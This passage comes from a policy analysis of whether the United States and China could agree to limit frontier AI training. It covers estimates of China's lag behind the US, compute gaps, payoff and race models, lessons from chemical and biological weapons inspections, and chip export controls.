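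The other precedents give less reason to hope that such an agency would limit its sponsors. Since 1975 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has added members, goods and conditions, but it has never restricted its members' own weapons. Resolution 1540 has not restricted its sponsors' weapons in 22 years either. Both have grown by placing more requirements on buyers, exporters and poorer governments. A third-party AI agency could develop in the same way, while its sponsors cited it as proof that they were dealing with the danger.

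MacCarthy and Schonander would accept a more limited outcome. They thought the talks might extend to red lines and limits on releases once the two countries trusted each other more, but they wanted any global forum that grew out of the talks to remain strictly non-regulatory. Such a forum might help both countries make their models safer, but it would not give either a way to stop the other from training a dangerous one.

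A third-party agency could still make it easier to limit the United States and China later, depending on how its sponsors designed it. If the chip registry covered every large data center, including those in the two countries, future inspectors would have records to check and staff who knew how to check them. If it covered only exports to other countries, negotiators who later wanted to limit American and Chinese training runs would first have to find out what chips the two countries had.

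## How large the lead is and when it makes limits unattractive

Whether the United States would refuse limits, as the sceptics expect, depends partly on the size of its lead. Chinese companies are between two and nine months behind, judging by the best publicly available models. They are much further behind in computing power and will probably remain so for years.

### How many months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' results on many tests into a single score. By that score, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The comparison ends with models from December 2025, so it leaves out the Chinese releases of 2026.

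A more recent paper, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), gives a shorter lag. It compares each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

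American analysts and officials tend to estimate a larger lead. The Commerce Department's testing center put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In November, Dan Wang wrote in *America and China*, in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, that American laboratories led by six to nine months.

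### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from when the gap is measured. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's method. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days behind because no better open-weight model had appeared. The gap therefore looks small just after a Chinese release and larger a few months later.

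The choice of tests matters more. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally train it on the answers, but they can't easily do either with a private test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones. The American testing center also used private tests, and DeepSeek's model did worse on them than the company's own report suggested.

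Developers also choose which results to publish. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot reported, according to the blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The two models look fairly close on those tests, but Kimi K3 was further behind on hacking ability, which a defence ministry would care about more. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in the same month, July 2026, American and British government testers gave Kimi K3 a hacking score of 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent.

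People often cite the gap between open-weight and closed models as China's lag, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that this gap had averaged four months since January 2026. But this measure leaves out China's closed models, some of which may be better.

Even if everyone agreed on the length of the lead in months, its value would depend on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the open-weight lag at about 4.4 months and calculated that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could. That ratio corresponds to closed models' task length doubling every 5.5 months. If task length doubled every two months, the same lag would mean tasks more than four times as long. A lead of the same number of months could therefore become much more valuable if AI systems speed up AI research.

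### The gap in computing power

The compute gap is far wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines satellite photographs of one of China's largest AI data centers, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs to calculate how much power the buildings could use. In some pictures the cooling fans had left coloured ghost images, which showed that the fans were turning and that the building was probably in operation.

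From Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the weaker 910B. A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, an American chip that analysts use as a unit. By this estimate, Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, had about 14 times as much.

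Cottier and Bye's estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Even the top of that range leaves a very large gap, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 only in early 2028. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth, Cottier and Bye thought only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

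Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the American lead, since China may spread its chips over more places. Wang thought the United States had roughly seven times as much total compute as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the ratio at nine to one, but estimated that one leading American laboratory had only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart.

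Companies with much less compute are only months behind, partly because following takes less compute than leading. A company can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation, and it can read about methods that others have found. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined whether distillation and talent could make up for a shortage of compute, after a year in which Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. These methods help a follower stay close, but they are less useful for overtaking, because a company that reaches the front has no stronger model to copy.

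Some of the limits an agency might impose would let the leading country keep most of its compute advantage. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and they agree to use half a unit each on research. The United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack used this reasoning to argue that the United States can accept slower research, since it could still run far more AI systems than China in its economy and armed forces. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already argued that the main American advantage was the number of AI workers its chips could run, and that preventing China from matching American models was the wrong focus.

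If they are right, Washington has less to fear from a limit on training than it seems to believe. But the argument depends on keeping the chips and models from China. Parrack called the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model or its methods overnight, and thought slowing down would give laboratories time to improve their security.

### What neither government can see

All the comparisons of models use publicly available systems. Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In September OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns. While a company withholds such a model, public tests will understate its lead, and the model may still help the company's researchers build the next one.

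Each government can ask its own companies what they have but must guess or spy to learn what the other country's companies have, so both can easily be too optimistic. Trump says the US lead is large, and his own testing center's estimate of eight months doesn't clearly contradict him.

The evidence about Beijing's view is indirect. Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that they lack compute, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations of overtaking the United States. Chinese officials have presumably heard the same in private.

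But China's leaders may not think the best model decides the contest. According to Brookings, Chinese laboratories concentrate on making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting AI into physical machines, partly because of Beijing's priorities. If Beijing cares most about factories and robots, it could believe it was winning even while its best model was seven months behind. Both governments might then sincerely expect to win.

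### When a limit is better than a race

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that a state's incentives when it joins an agreement might "depend sensitively" on the gap between the leader and the next country. The paper proposes treating states as rational actors with beliefs about the danger of advanced AI and their chances of developing it first, but does not put numbers on those beliefs. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the beliefs would interact.

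Let p be a country's chance of winning the race, and let d be the chance that the race ends in a disaster that hurts everyone. Winning is worth W, losing is worth L, and a disaster costs D. Racing is then worth

(1 − d)(pW + (1 − p)L) − dD

The alternative is a verified limit that both countries accept. It is worth A to the country if both comply. There is a chance c that the rival cheats without getting caught, which would cost K, so the limit is worth

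A − cK

This example uses W = 100, L = −50, D = 500, A = 40, c = 0.05 and K = 50, where zero is roughly the country's position today. The limit is worth 40 − 2.5 = 37.5. For a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning, a race without danger would be worth 80 − 10 = 70. Each percentage point of danger lowers that value by 5.7, of which 0.7 comes from the smaller chance of getting the 70 and 5 from the added risk of losing 500. Once d exceeds about 5.7 per cent, the race is worth less than 37.5 and the leader should prefer the limit.

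| Chance of winning | Value of racing without danger | The country prefers the limit when the danger is |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | At any level, even zero |
| 80% | 70 | Above about 5.7% |
| 95% | 92.5 | Above about 9.3% |
| 100% | 100 | Above about 10.4% |

A larger lead does make a limit less attractive, as the sceptics expect. With these numbers, a country that thinks the race is perfectly safe should sign only if its chance of winning is below 58 per cent. But even a country that was certain to win would sign if it put the chance of disaster at 11 per cent. Finke recalled that John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. A president who thought AI was that dangerous would want the limit however far ahead his country was.

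The result is more sensitive to how bad a disaster would be. If D is 100 instead of 500, so that a disaster is only twice as bad as losing the race, the leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning refuses limits until the danger reaches 19 per cent. Raising the chance of undetected cheating from 5 to 50 per cent has a smaller effect, moving the same leader's threshold from 5.7 to 9.6 per cent. So a president who refuses limits may be very confident of winning, or may doubt that a disaster would be so bad.

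### Terms that preserve the lead

A follower with a 20 per cent chance of winning values the race at 20 − 40, or −20, even if the race is safe. It should therefore accept any limit worth at least −20 overall. Since the risk of cheating lowers a limit's value by 2.5, the lowest A it would accept is −17.5. It would sign an agreement that left it worse off than today, because it expects the race to leave it even worse off.

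China has shown no sign of accepting such terms. Chinese leaders may think their chances are better than 20 per cent, or that losing would be less harmful than the formula implies, since a country with nuclear weapons might survive second place quite well. If L is zero for China, China would want an A of at least 22.5. Its leaders may also doubt that the United States would keep to the agreement once it was further ahead.

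Each country's value of A depends on the terms of the limit. A freeze at today's levels raises A for the leader and lowers it for the follower, while a single ceiling does the opposite. Suppose the limit creates 80 units of value and the terms decide only how the two countries share them.

| Terms | A for the leader / follower | Leader with an 80% chance signs if danger is | Follower with a 20% chance signs if danger is | Follower that thinks it has a 50% chance signs if danger is |
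|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower catches up | 10 / 70 | Above 11.0% | At any level | At any level |
| Even shares | 40 / 40 | Above 5.7% | At any level | At any level |
| Part of the lead stays | 60 / 20 | Above 2.2% | At any level | Above 1.4% |
| Nearly all of it stays | 75 / 5 | At any level | At any level | Above 4.3% |

When the two countries agree about who is likely to win, both would accept some terms even if the race were safe, because the leader gets most of the value and the follower avoids a race it would probably lose. Terms are harder to find when their beliefs conflict. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each needs an A of 72.5 before it will give up a safe race, but there are only 80 units to share. No division will satisfy both until both put the danger at 5.7 per cent or more.

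A disputed lead is therefore worse for an agency than a large one. A shared way of measuring capabilities might help if it convinced the more optimistic government that it was wrong. It could also backfire, because a leader that learned it was further ahead than it thought would ask for better terms.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that both countries face the same danger, d, but their governments may estimate it differently. Suppose the leader puts it at 2 per cent and the follower at 10 per cent. The leader would refuse even shares but sign if its share rose to about 61, and the follower would accept that. The country that is more afraid therefore gets worse terms, which gives a government that knows this a reason to sound calm in public. Dismissive remarks from either capital may not reflect what officials think.

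The limit in the formula also removes the danger completely, which favours the advocates' case. Under a real limit, small training runs, secret projects or existing models might still cause a disaster. If the limit only halved the danger, the leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would reject it until d reached about 10.8 per cent instead of 5.7.

The leaders who decide whether to accept a limit may not judge it by the national interest alone. If an American president accepted one, companies that had borrowed heavily to build data centers would object immediately, while voters would never notice the disaster it had prevented. Chinese officials responsible for economic growth might also disagree with those responsible for security. These domestic interests could block an agreement that would benefit the country, or produce one that mainly benefits the companies already at the frontier.

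The formula leaves out third countries too. Finke imagined an agreement between China and the members of NATO, and a country outside the agreement that bought enough chips to reach the permitted limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far has taken about four months, so Finke recommended letting members withdraw on four months' notice. The possibility of such a country lowers A for both rivals. The formula also leaves out the harm that a disaster would do to everybody else, since neither government has to bear it.

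### The race model

The most important simplification is that d stays the same regardless of the size of the lead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model in which the danger depends on how close the race is. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (no danger). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

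Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, it can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win. The follower could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to zero, and then its victory would be a disaster. If the leader were any more careful, the follower could win with less risk and would gain by doing so. The leader therefore stays at 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. With a lead of 0.8, the leader can be much more careful and still win, and the chance falls to 20 per cent.

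Hostility also affects the risk. If each team thinks the other's victory would be half as good as its own, a leader ahead by 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops from 70 to 40 per cent. The follower has less reason to take risks when losing would be less bad for it. These leads don't convert into months, so the percentages don't describe the present race, but it is plausible that less hostility would make disaster less likely.

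In the payoff calculation, a large lead makes the leader less willing to sign. In the race model, it also makes an agreement less urgent, provided the leader uses its advantage to improve safety. A close race is more dangerous and lowers the leader's chance of winning, both of which make a limit more attractive. If Chinese models are only three months behind, Washington has more reason to negotiate than it would have had with a 14-month lead. But Washington has to believe the gap is that small, and each new American model makes a 14-month lead easier to believe.

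Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information about capabilities could make the race more dangerous. In their model, two hostile teams have capabilities that fall at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, it averages about 67 per cent, because teams that can see they are nearly level cut safety to get ahead. Inspectors who told two rivals how close they were, without limiting either, might therefore do more harm than good.

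## Whether inspection would reveal too much

A government that limits its own AI will want proof that its rival is doing the same, and the surest way to get it is to send inspectors. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help their government steal the rival's technology or bomb its facilities. Coe and Vaynman, who explained the non-proliferation treaty as collusion, built a wider theory of arms control on this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019).

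They argued that an agreement must let each side see enough to catch the other cheating, but not so much that it gains a military advantage. If catching cheating takes more openness than the inspected country can safely allow, no agreement will work, even one that would leave both countries better off.

### How much openness a deal needs

A simplified version of their condition shows when a country will keep its promise:

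(p + q(1 − p))S ≥ pG − k

Here p is the chance that a period of secret cheating succeeds, and q is the chance that the other side catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The cheater gains G if it succeeds, loses S if the deal ends, and loses k just by trying. Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1. If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of success, inspectors need at least a 39 per cent chance of catching it to deter it. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, they need a 94 per cent chance.

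A government that can safely allow only enough access for a 60 per cent chance of detection could sign the first deal but not the second. Faster progress in AI would therefore make inspection harder to agree on, because a secret project might succeed before anyone noticed it.

How much inspection a country can safely allow depends on what else is at the site. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The Iraqi office that had hidden the weapons programs also ran his bodyguard. Coe and Vaynman argued that Iraq obstructed inspectors at these places to protect him, although it had suspended its programs by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States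 invaded in 2003.

A country may also oppose inspection to hide a weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the head of its navy department called the "bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit battleships, because spies could count them in the shipyards without any country having to admit inspectors.

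In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arms race only wastes money, so two countries that could inspect each other without risk would always agree to stop. But frontier AI makes money and has many civilian uses, so a government might refuse a limit even if inspectors learned only whether it was complying.

### Checking a training run without seeing the model

Satellites can find a large data center, but they can't show what its chips are computing. The two countries could avoid this problem by limiting the data centers themselves, but that would also restrict hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses them. A limit on training would harm the economy less, though it would be much harder to check.

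Suppose the two countries cap training runs at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a company owns a data center with 50,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, the chips can perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, so inspectors can't rule out a violation by counting chips. The company reports that it used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and spent the rest of the time answering customers' questions.

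A rival would learn very little about a model from the total number of operations used to train it. By a common rule of thumb, that total is about six times the number of parameters in the model multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about as many operations as training one with 1 trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, and a rival that knew only the total could not tell which the company had trained.

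Proving the figure is the hard part. The company could keep a log of what each chip did, and inspectors could choose entries at random and repeat the work on other computers. If the real training run were twice as large as reported and the company logged the second half as customer service, about 39 per cent of the entries would be false. Inspectors who checked ten entries at random would have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one false one.

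To repeat the work, however, the computers need the model, data and code that the company wants to protect. Researchers therefore propose small data centers that both countries have examined and secured, where the computers would report only whether the results matched the log.

Even then, inspectors at the company's site would learn how many chips it had and where its power and cooling equipment was. That would help a government plan the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and his colleagues described, although satellites already show some of it. China might also worry, as Britain once did, about revealing how much it has. Outsiders can only roughly estimate the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger, but an inspector would know the exact figure.

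### Chemical plants, which both countries open

The United States and China already accept compulsory inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons for every member. That makes it a better precedent for an AI agency than nuclear safeguards, which both countries accept only at civilian sites they choose to offer. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the ban with about 100 international civil servants, according to Uppsala University (2026).

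Routine inspections cover sites that a country has declared. The Convention lists dangerous chemicals and the ingredients for making them. Factories that handle more than set amounts of these must report what they do, and inspectors then check the reports. Inspectors kept a much closer watch on American weapons depots until 2023, when the United States finished destroying nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. In China they have monitored the destruction of shells that the Japanese army abandoned there in 1945.

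A challenge inspection can happen anywhere in a member's territory, including at a secret military base. Any other member can request one, and the organisation's council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the accused country at least 12 hours' notice of the location before inspectors arrive. The country then has up to 108 hours to let them into the requested area, and they watch the exits while they wait. The team cannot include anyone from the accusing or the accused country.

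The annex also protects secrets through a procedure called managed access. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present. It must make "every reasonable effort" to show in another way that anything it keeps hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons.

The U.S. Congress wanted more protection than that. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. It forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad, a restriction the Senate had already demanded when it approved the treaty. An FBI agent must accompany every team. If a factory owner objects to a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. If the United States has to pay damages because of an inspector's misconduct, it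 must impose sanctions on that inspector for at least ten years.

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* pointed out in 2003 that the Convention has no provision for refusing an inspection. Critics thought that the US president's power to refuse one would encourage other governments to claim the same right, even if no president ever refused.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so there is no record of whether one would reveal too much. The OPCW completed a trial inspection in the United States in 2001, but a country that volunteers is easier to inspect than one suspected of cheating. The United States has accused Iran of breaking the Convention without asking for an inspection. In April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting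 a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

Governments have reasons not to request an inspection when they suspect a violation. The accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent. The Convention is therefore strong evidence that both powers will admit inspectors to private factories and declared weapons sites, but it doesn't show what either would do if inspectors asked to enter a secret weapons site.

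### The biological inspections that Washington refused

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. They had a 218-page draft by July 2001, when the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them the United States could not support it "even with changes". The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), published by the U.S. State Department, gives two main reasons.

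Mahley said first that the inspections would not work. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so the factories that make them are few and easy to recognise, but almost any biology laboratory of a reasonable size could work on biological weapons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they opened, closed and moved. American officials had studied the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce accurate information.

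He also thought the visits would be dangerous. The United States had the largest declared program for defending against biological weapons, and inspectors might learn what it could not defend against. A drug factory's total capacity could reveal the expected size of a market, and the arrangement of its machines could reveal how the company kept its costs down. A company that hid these details might look guilty.

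If Mahley was right, even moderate access would have been too risky, and no amount would have reassured anyone. Others disagreed. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* reports that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. It also quotes Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Bill Clinton's White House, as saying that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

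The talks might have failed anyway, because some countries wanted the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment. But the American fear of exposure was real. That September, newspapers revealed that the government had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Inspectors could easily have taken it for a weapons plant.

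### Which case AI resembles

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites to inspect | A limited number of recognisable factories | Thousands of laboratories, which change often | A few very large data centers, or many smaller ones if companies spread out their training |
| Evidence of a violation | Banned substances and their traces | Equipment and organisms that often have innocent uses | Records of chip use, which an owner could forge |
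| Other secrets at the site | Industrial processes | Drug manufacturing and biological defence | Models, training methods, customers' data and military work |
| Value of what states give up | Fairly low by the 1990s | Low for the United States, which had renounced the weapons | Very high |

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control inspectors need more access when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, and that they see more secrets when the technology is part of ordinary industry. A fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons has both problems. An article in War on the Rocks drew on this study and placed frontier compute uneasily between the chemical and biological cases.

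AI also has both, but it is closer to the chemical case because it depends on thousands of scarce chips. If companies spread their training across many small sites, AI would be more like the biological case.

Commercial secrets make AI more like the biological case, and may be harder to protect. Someone who copies a model's parameters has the finished product, while someone who has seen a chemical plant would still need years to build one. Managed access would not help much, because an AI inspector needs to find out what the computers are doing, whereas a chemical inspector can work with them logged off. The 108-hour delay would also be far too long, because a company could delete a model or send it elsewhere over a cable while inspectors watched the gates.

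Military work increases the risk that inspection would reveal too much. An army can fairly easily keep its secret projects away from a fertiliser factory, but it may share a data center or a model with civilians.

The United States no longer much wanted chemical weapons when it gave them up. Congress had ordered the destruction of the stockpile independently of the Convention. Some people objected to losing the option of retaliating in kind, which the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* called a "unilateral concession". But the armed forces had other ways to deter an attack, including nuclear weapons.

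A government that has lost interest in a weapon may still refuse inspections. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 but still refused inspections in 2001, because inspectors might see other things it had come to value. With AI, both governments want what an agency would limit, and they also have nearby secrets that inspectors might see. They would probably find AI inspections harder to accept than chemical or biological ones.

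### What inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues divided the inspectors' job into four questions. Did an owner train and use its models as it claims? Do the models have the properties the rules require? Do the records account for all the chips in known data centers? Are there hidden data centers? A cheater has to fool the inspectors on only one of these, so an agency would need reliable answers to all four. Even then, it could check only projects that used thousands of advanced chips for several months.

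They described six mostly separate ways to collect evidence, including chip features, outside sensors and interviews with staff. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) covered much of the same ground but gave more attention to locating chips and restricting their connections. The main methods in both studies vary widely in what they would reveal.

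| Method | What outsiders would learn | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips and install cameras | The number of chips and the inside of the building | Permission to enter |
| Chips that report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Chips that a government could not tamper with |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | How the owner has wired the chips, but not their code | Minor changes to existing equipment |
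| Sealed devices that read the data passing between chips | Only whether it matches the records, if the devices are secure | Suitable devices and software, and data centers that both sides trust |
| Power meters, combined with repeats of sampled work | Electricity use, and whether the samples match | Accurate meters, tests for forged code, and data centers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever employees know and will tell | Very little, though loyal employees might lie |

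Limits on the connections between chips look especially promising for two suspicious governments. Scher and Thiergart gave the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry answers to customers' questions, but not the much larger flow of data between thousands of chips training a model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables and make sure nobody changed them, but they would not need to see any code. The owner could not use those chips for large training runs, so the method suits a data center that only serves customers.

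The sealed devices would allow some training and could in theory reveal only violations. One design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if opened. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could develop and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also proposed special hardware inside data centers and a separate data center that both sides had checked. It described agreement on detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons as much less likely.

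Most of these methods were years from use. Baker and colleagues expected cheaters to find ways around the chip features and sensors until engineers had made substantial progress. They thought the approaches that rely on employees could start soonest.

More human access can often replace missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart emphasised. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes this idea furthest, proposing that American and Chinese auditors monitor frontier laboratories in each other's countries. This would need little new equipment, because the auditors would use systems that the companies already have for watching their own employees. But a Chinese auditor skilled enough to recognise a forbidden experiment at OpenAI would also understand the permitted ones, and could describe them to people in China.

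### What the two governments might tolerate

The United States and China could probably tolerate chip counts and cameras at some commercial data centers. These measures would show little about the models, and satellites and company announcements already reveal part of what inspectors would see. China might be more reluctant because it keeps more of its economy secret and has a chip shortage to hide, although it already admits chemical weapons inspectors.

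Sealed devices would be harder to accept, because each government would wonder what the other had hidden inside them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold in China could report their location or shut down on command. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The United States has kept Huawei's equipment out of its telephone networks because of similar fears. Engineers from both countries might overcome the suspicion by building the devices together and taking apart a random sample, but that would take years.

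Neither government is likely to let the other's auditors into its leading laboratories while each thinks it can win. Chinese officials might also fear that American auditors would recruit their best researchers.

An AI agency could make inspections easier to accept by using inspectors from other countries and telling each government only whether its rival had complied. Coe and Vaynman noted that this would in principle remove the conflict between openness and security, but both sides would have to trust the agency's staff to report violations and keep everything else secret. China would worry about infiltration because the CIA had penetrated inspection teams in Iraq, and American officials would have the same worry about Chinese spies.

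Both governments would almost certainly demand a way to keep inspectors out of military data centers, as Congress did for chemical sites. The chemical exemption has caused little trouble, partly because few governments think the United States is likely to have a secret stock of nerve gas. A secret training run would be much more tempting, and an exempt data center would be the obvious place for it. With present methods, the access both countries would accept is therefore probably too limited to prove that neither is breaking a cap on training. It might be enough to verify a narrower promise, such as not using certain commercial data centers for frontier training.

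The United States and China could come to accept more inspection, because agencies that guard secrets tend to exaggerate what an inspector would learn. When Soviet leaders reconsidered inspections in the 1980s, they decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that governments must be willing to make a deal before the details of enforcement matter, and the Soviet leaders who changed their position on inspections wanted a deal.

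A trial could show which fears are justified. In 1989, while the chemical weapons treaty was under negotiation, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles and hold trial inspections. A similar trial for AI could use one ordinary data center in each country, with no frontier models on site. Each government's own experts could then work out what the visitors had learned.

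## Whether chip export controls could buy Chinese participation

China might accept limits on its frontier AI, or let outsiders inspect it, if the United States relaxed its export controls in return. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to offer because China's delegation at Geneva in 2024 protested most about American restrictions on technology.

### How the controls work

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to sell China advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. It normally refuses to grant one. The rule also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia.

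The bureau sorts chips by a score, which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, which is above the limit of 4,800.

The first version of the rule restricted a chip only if it also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its chips and kept selling them. The bureau dropped the link test a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores well below the limit but has a lot of fast memory. The H20 is therefore poor for training a large model but quite good for running one.

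| Nvidia chip | Score | Status in China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | About 15,800 | Off limits since October 2022 |
| H800 (an H100 with slower links) | About 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, and again from that summer with a licence |
| H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) | About 15,800 | Off limits until the United States eased its licensing policy in January 2026 |

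### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 in China, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the administration reversed the decision. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales, after Trump, by his own account, had first asked for 20 per cent.

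By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October, so a 15 per cent share would have been about $7.5 million.

That December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25 per cent cut of the sales. American law forbids the Commerce Department from charging a fee for an export licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia therefore routed the chips to China through the United States, where the government could collect the money as an import tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains.

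Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). China required its own import licences and approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

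The day before that announcement, as Trump left for Asia, the bureau issued a rule restricting the rental of chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been using them in data centers in countries such as Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a licence.

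The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026), it gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

### How an exchange might work

The simplest design releases chips in stages. Suppose the two countries agree on 600,000 chips in six equal shipments, three months apart. Before each shipment, inspectors must confirm that Chinese companies have kept to a cap on training. If China cheats after the third shipment, it keeps 300,000 chips but does not receive the rest. Each country risks only one step at a time, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to take most of its risk first.

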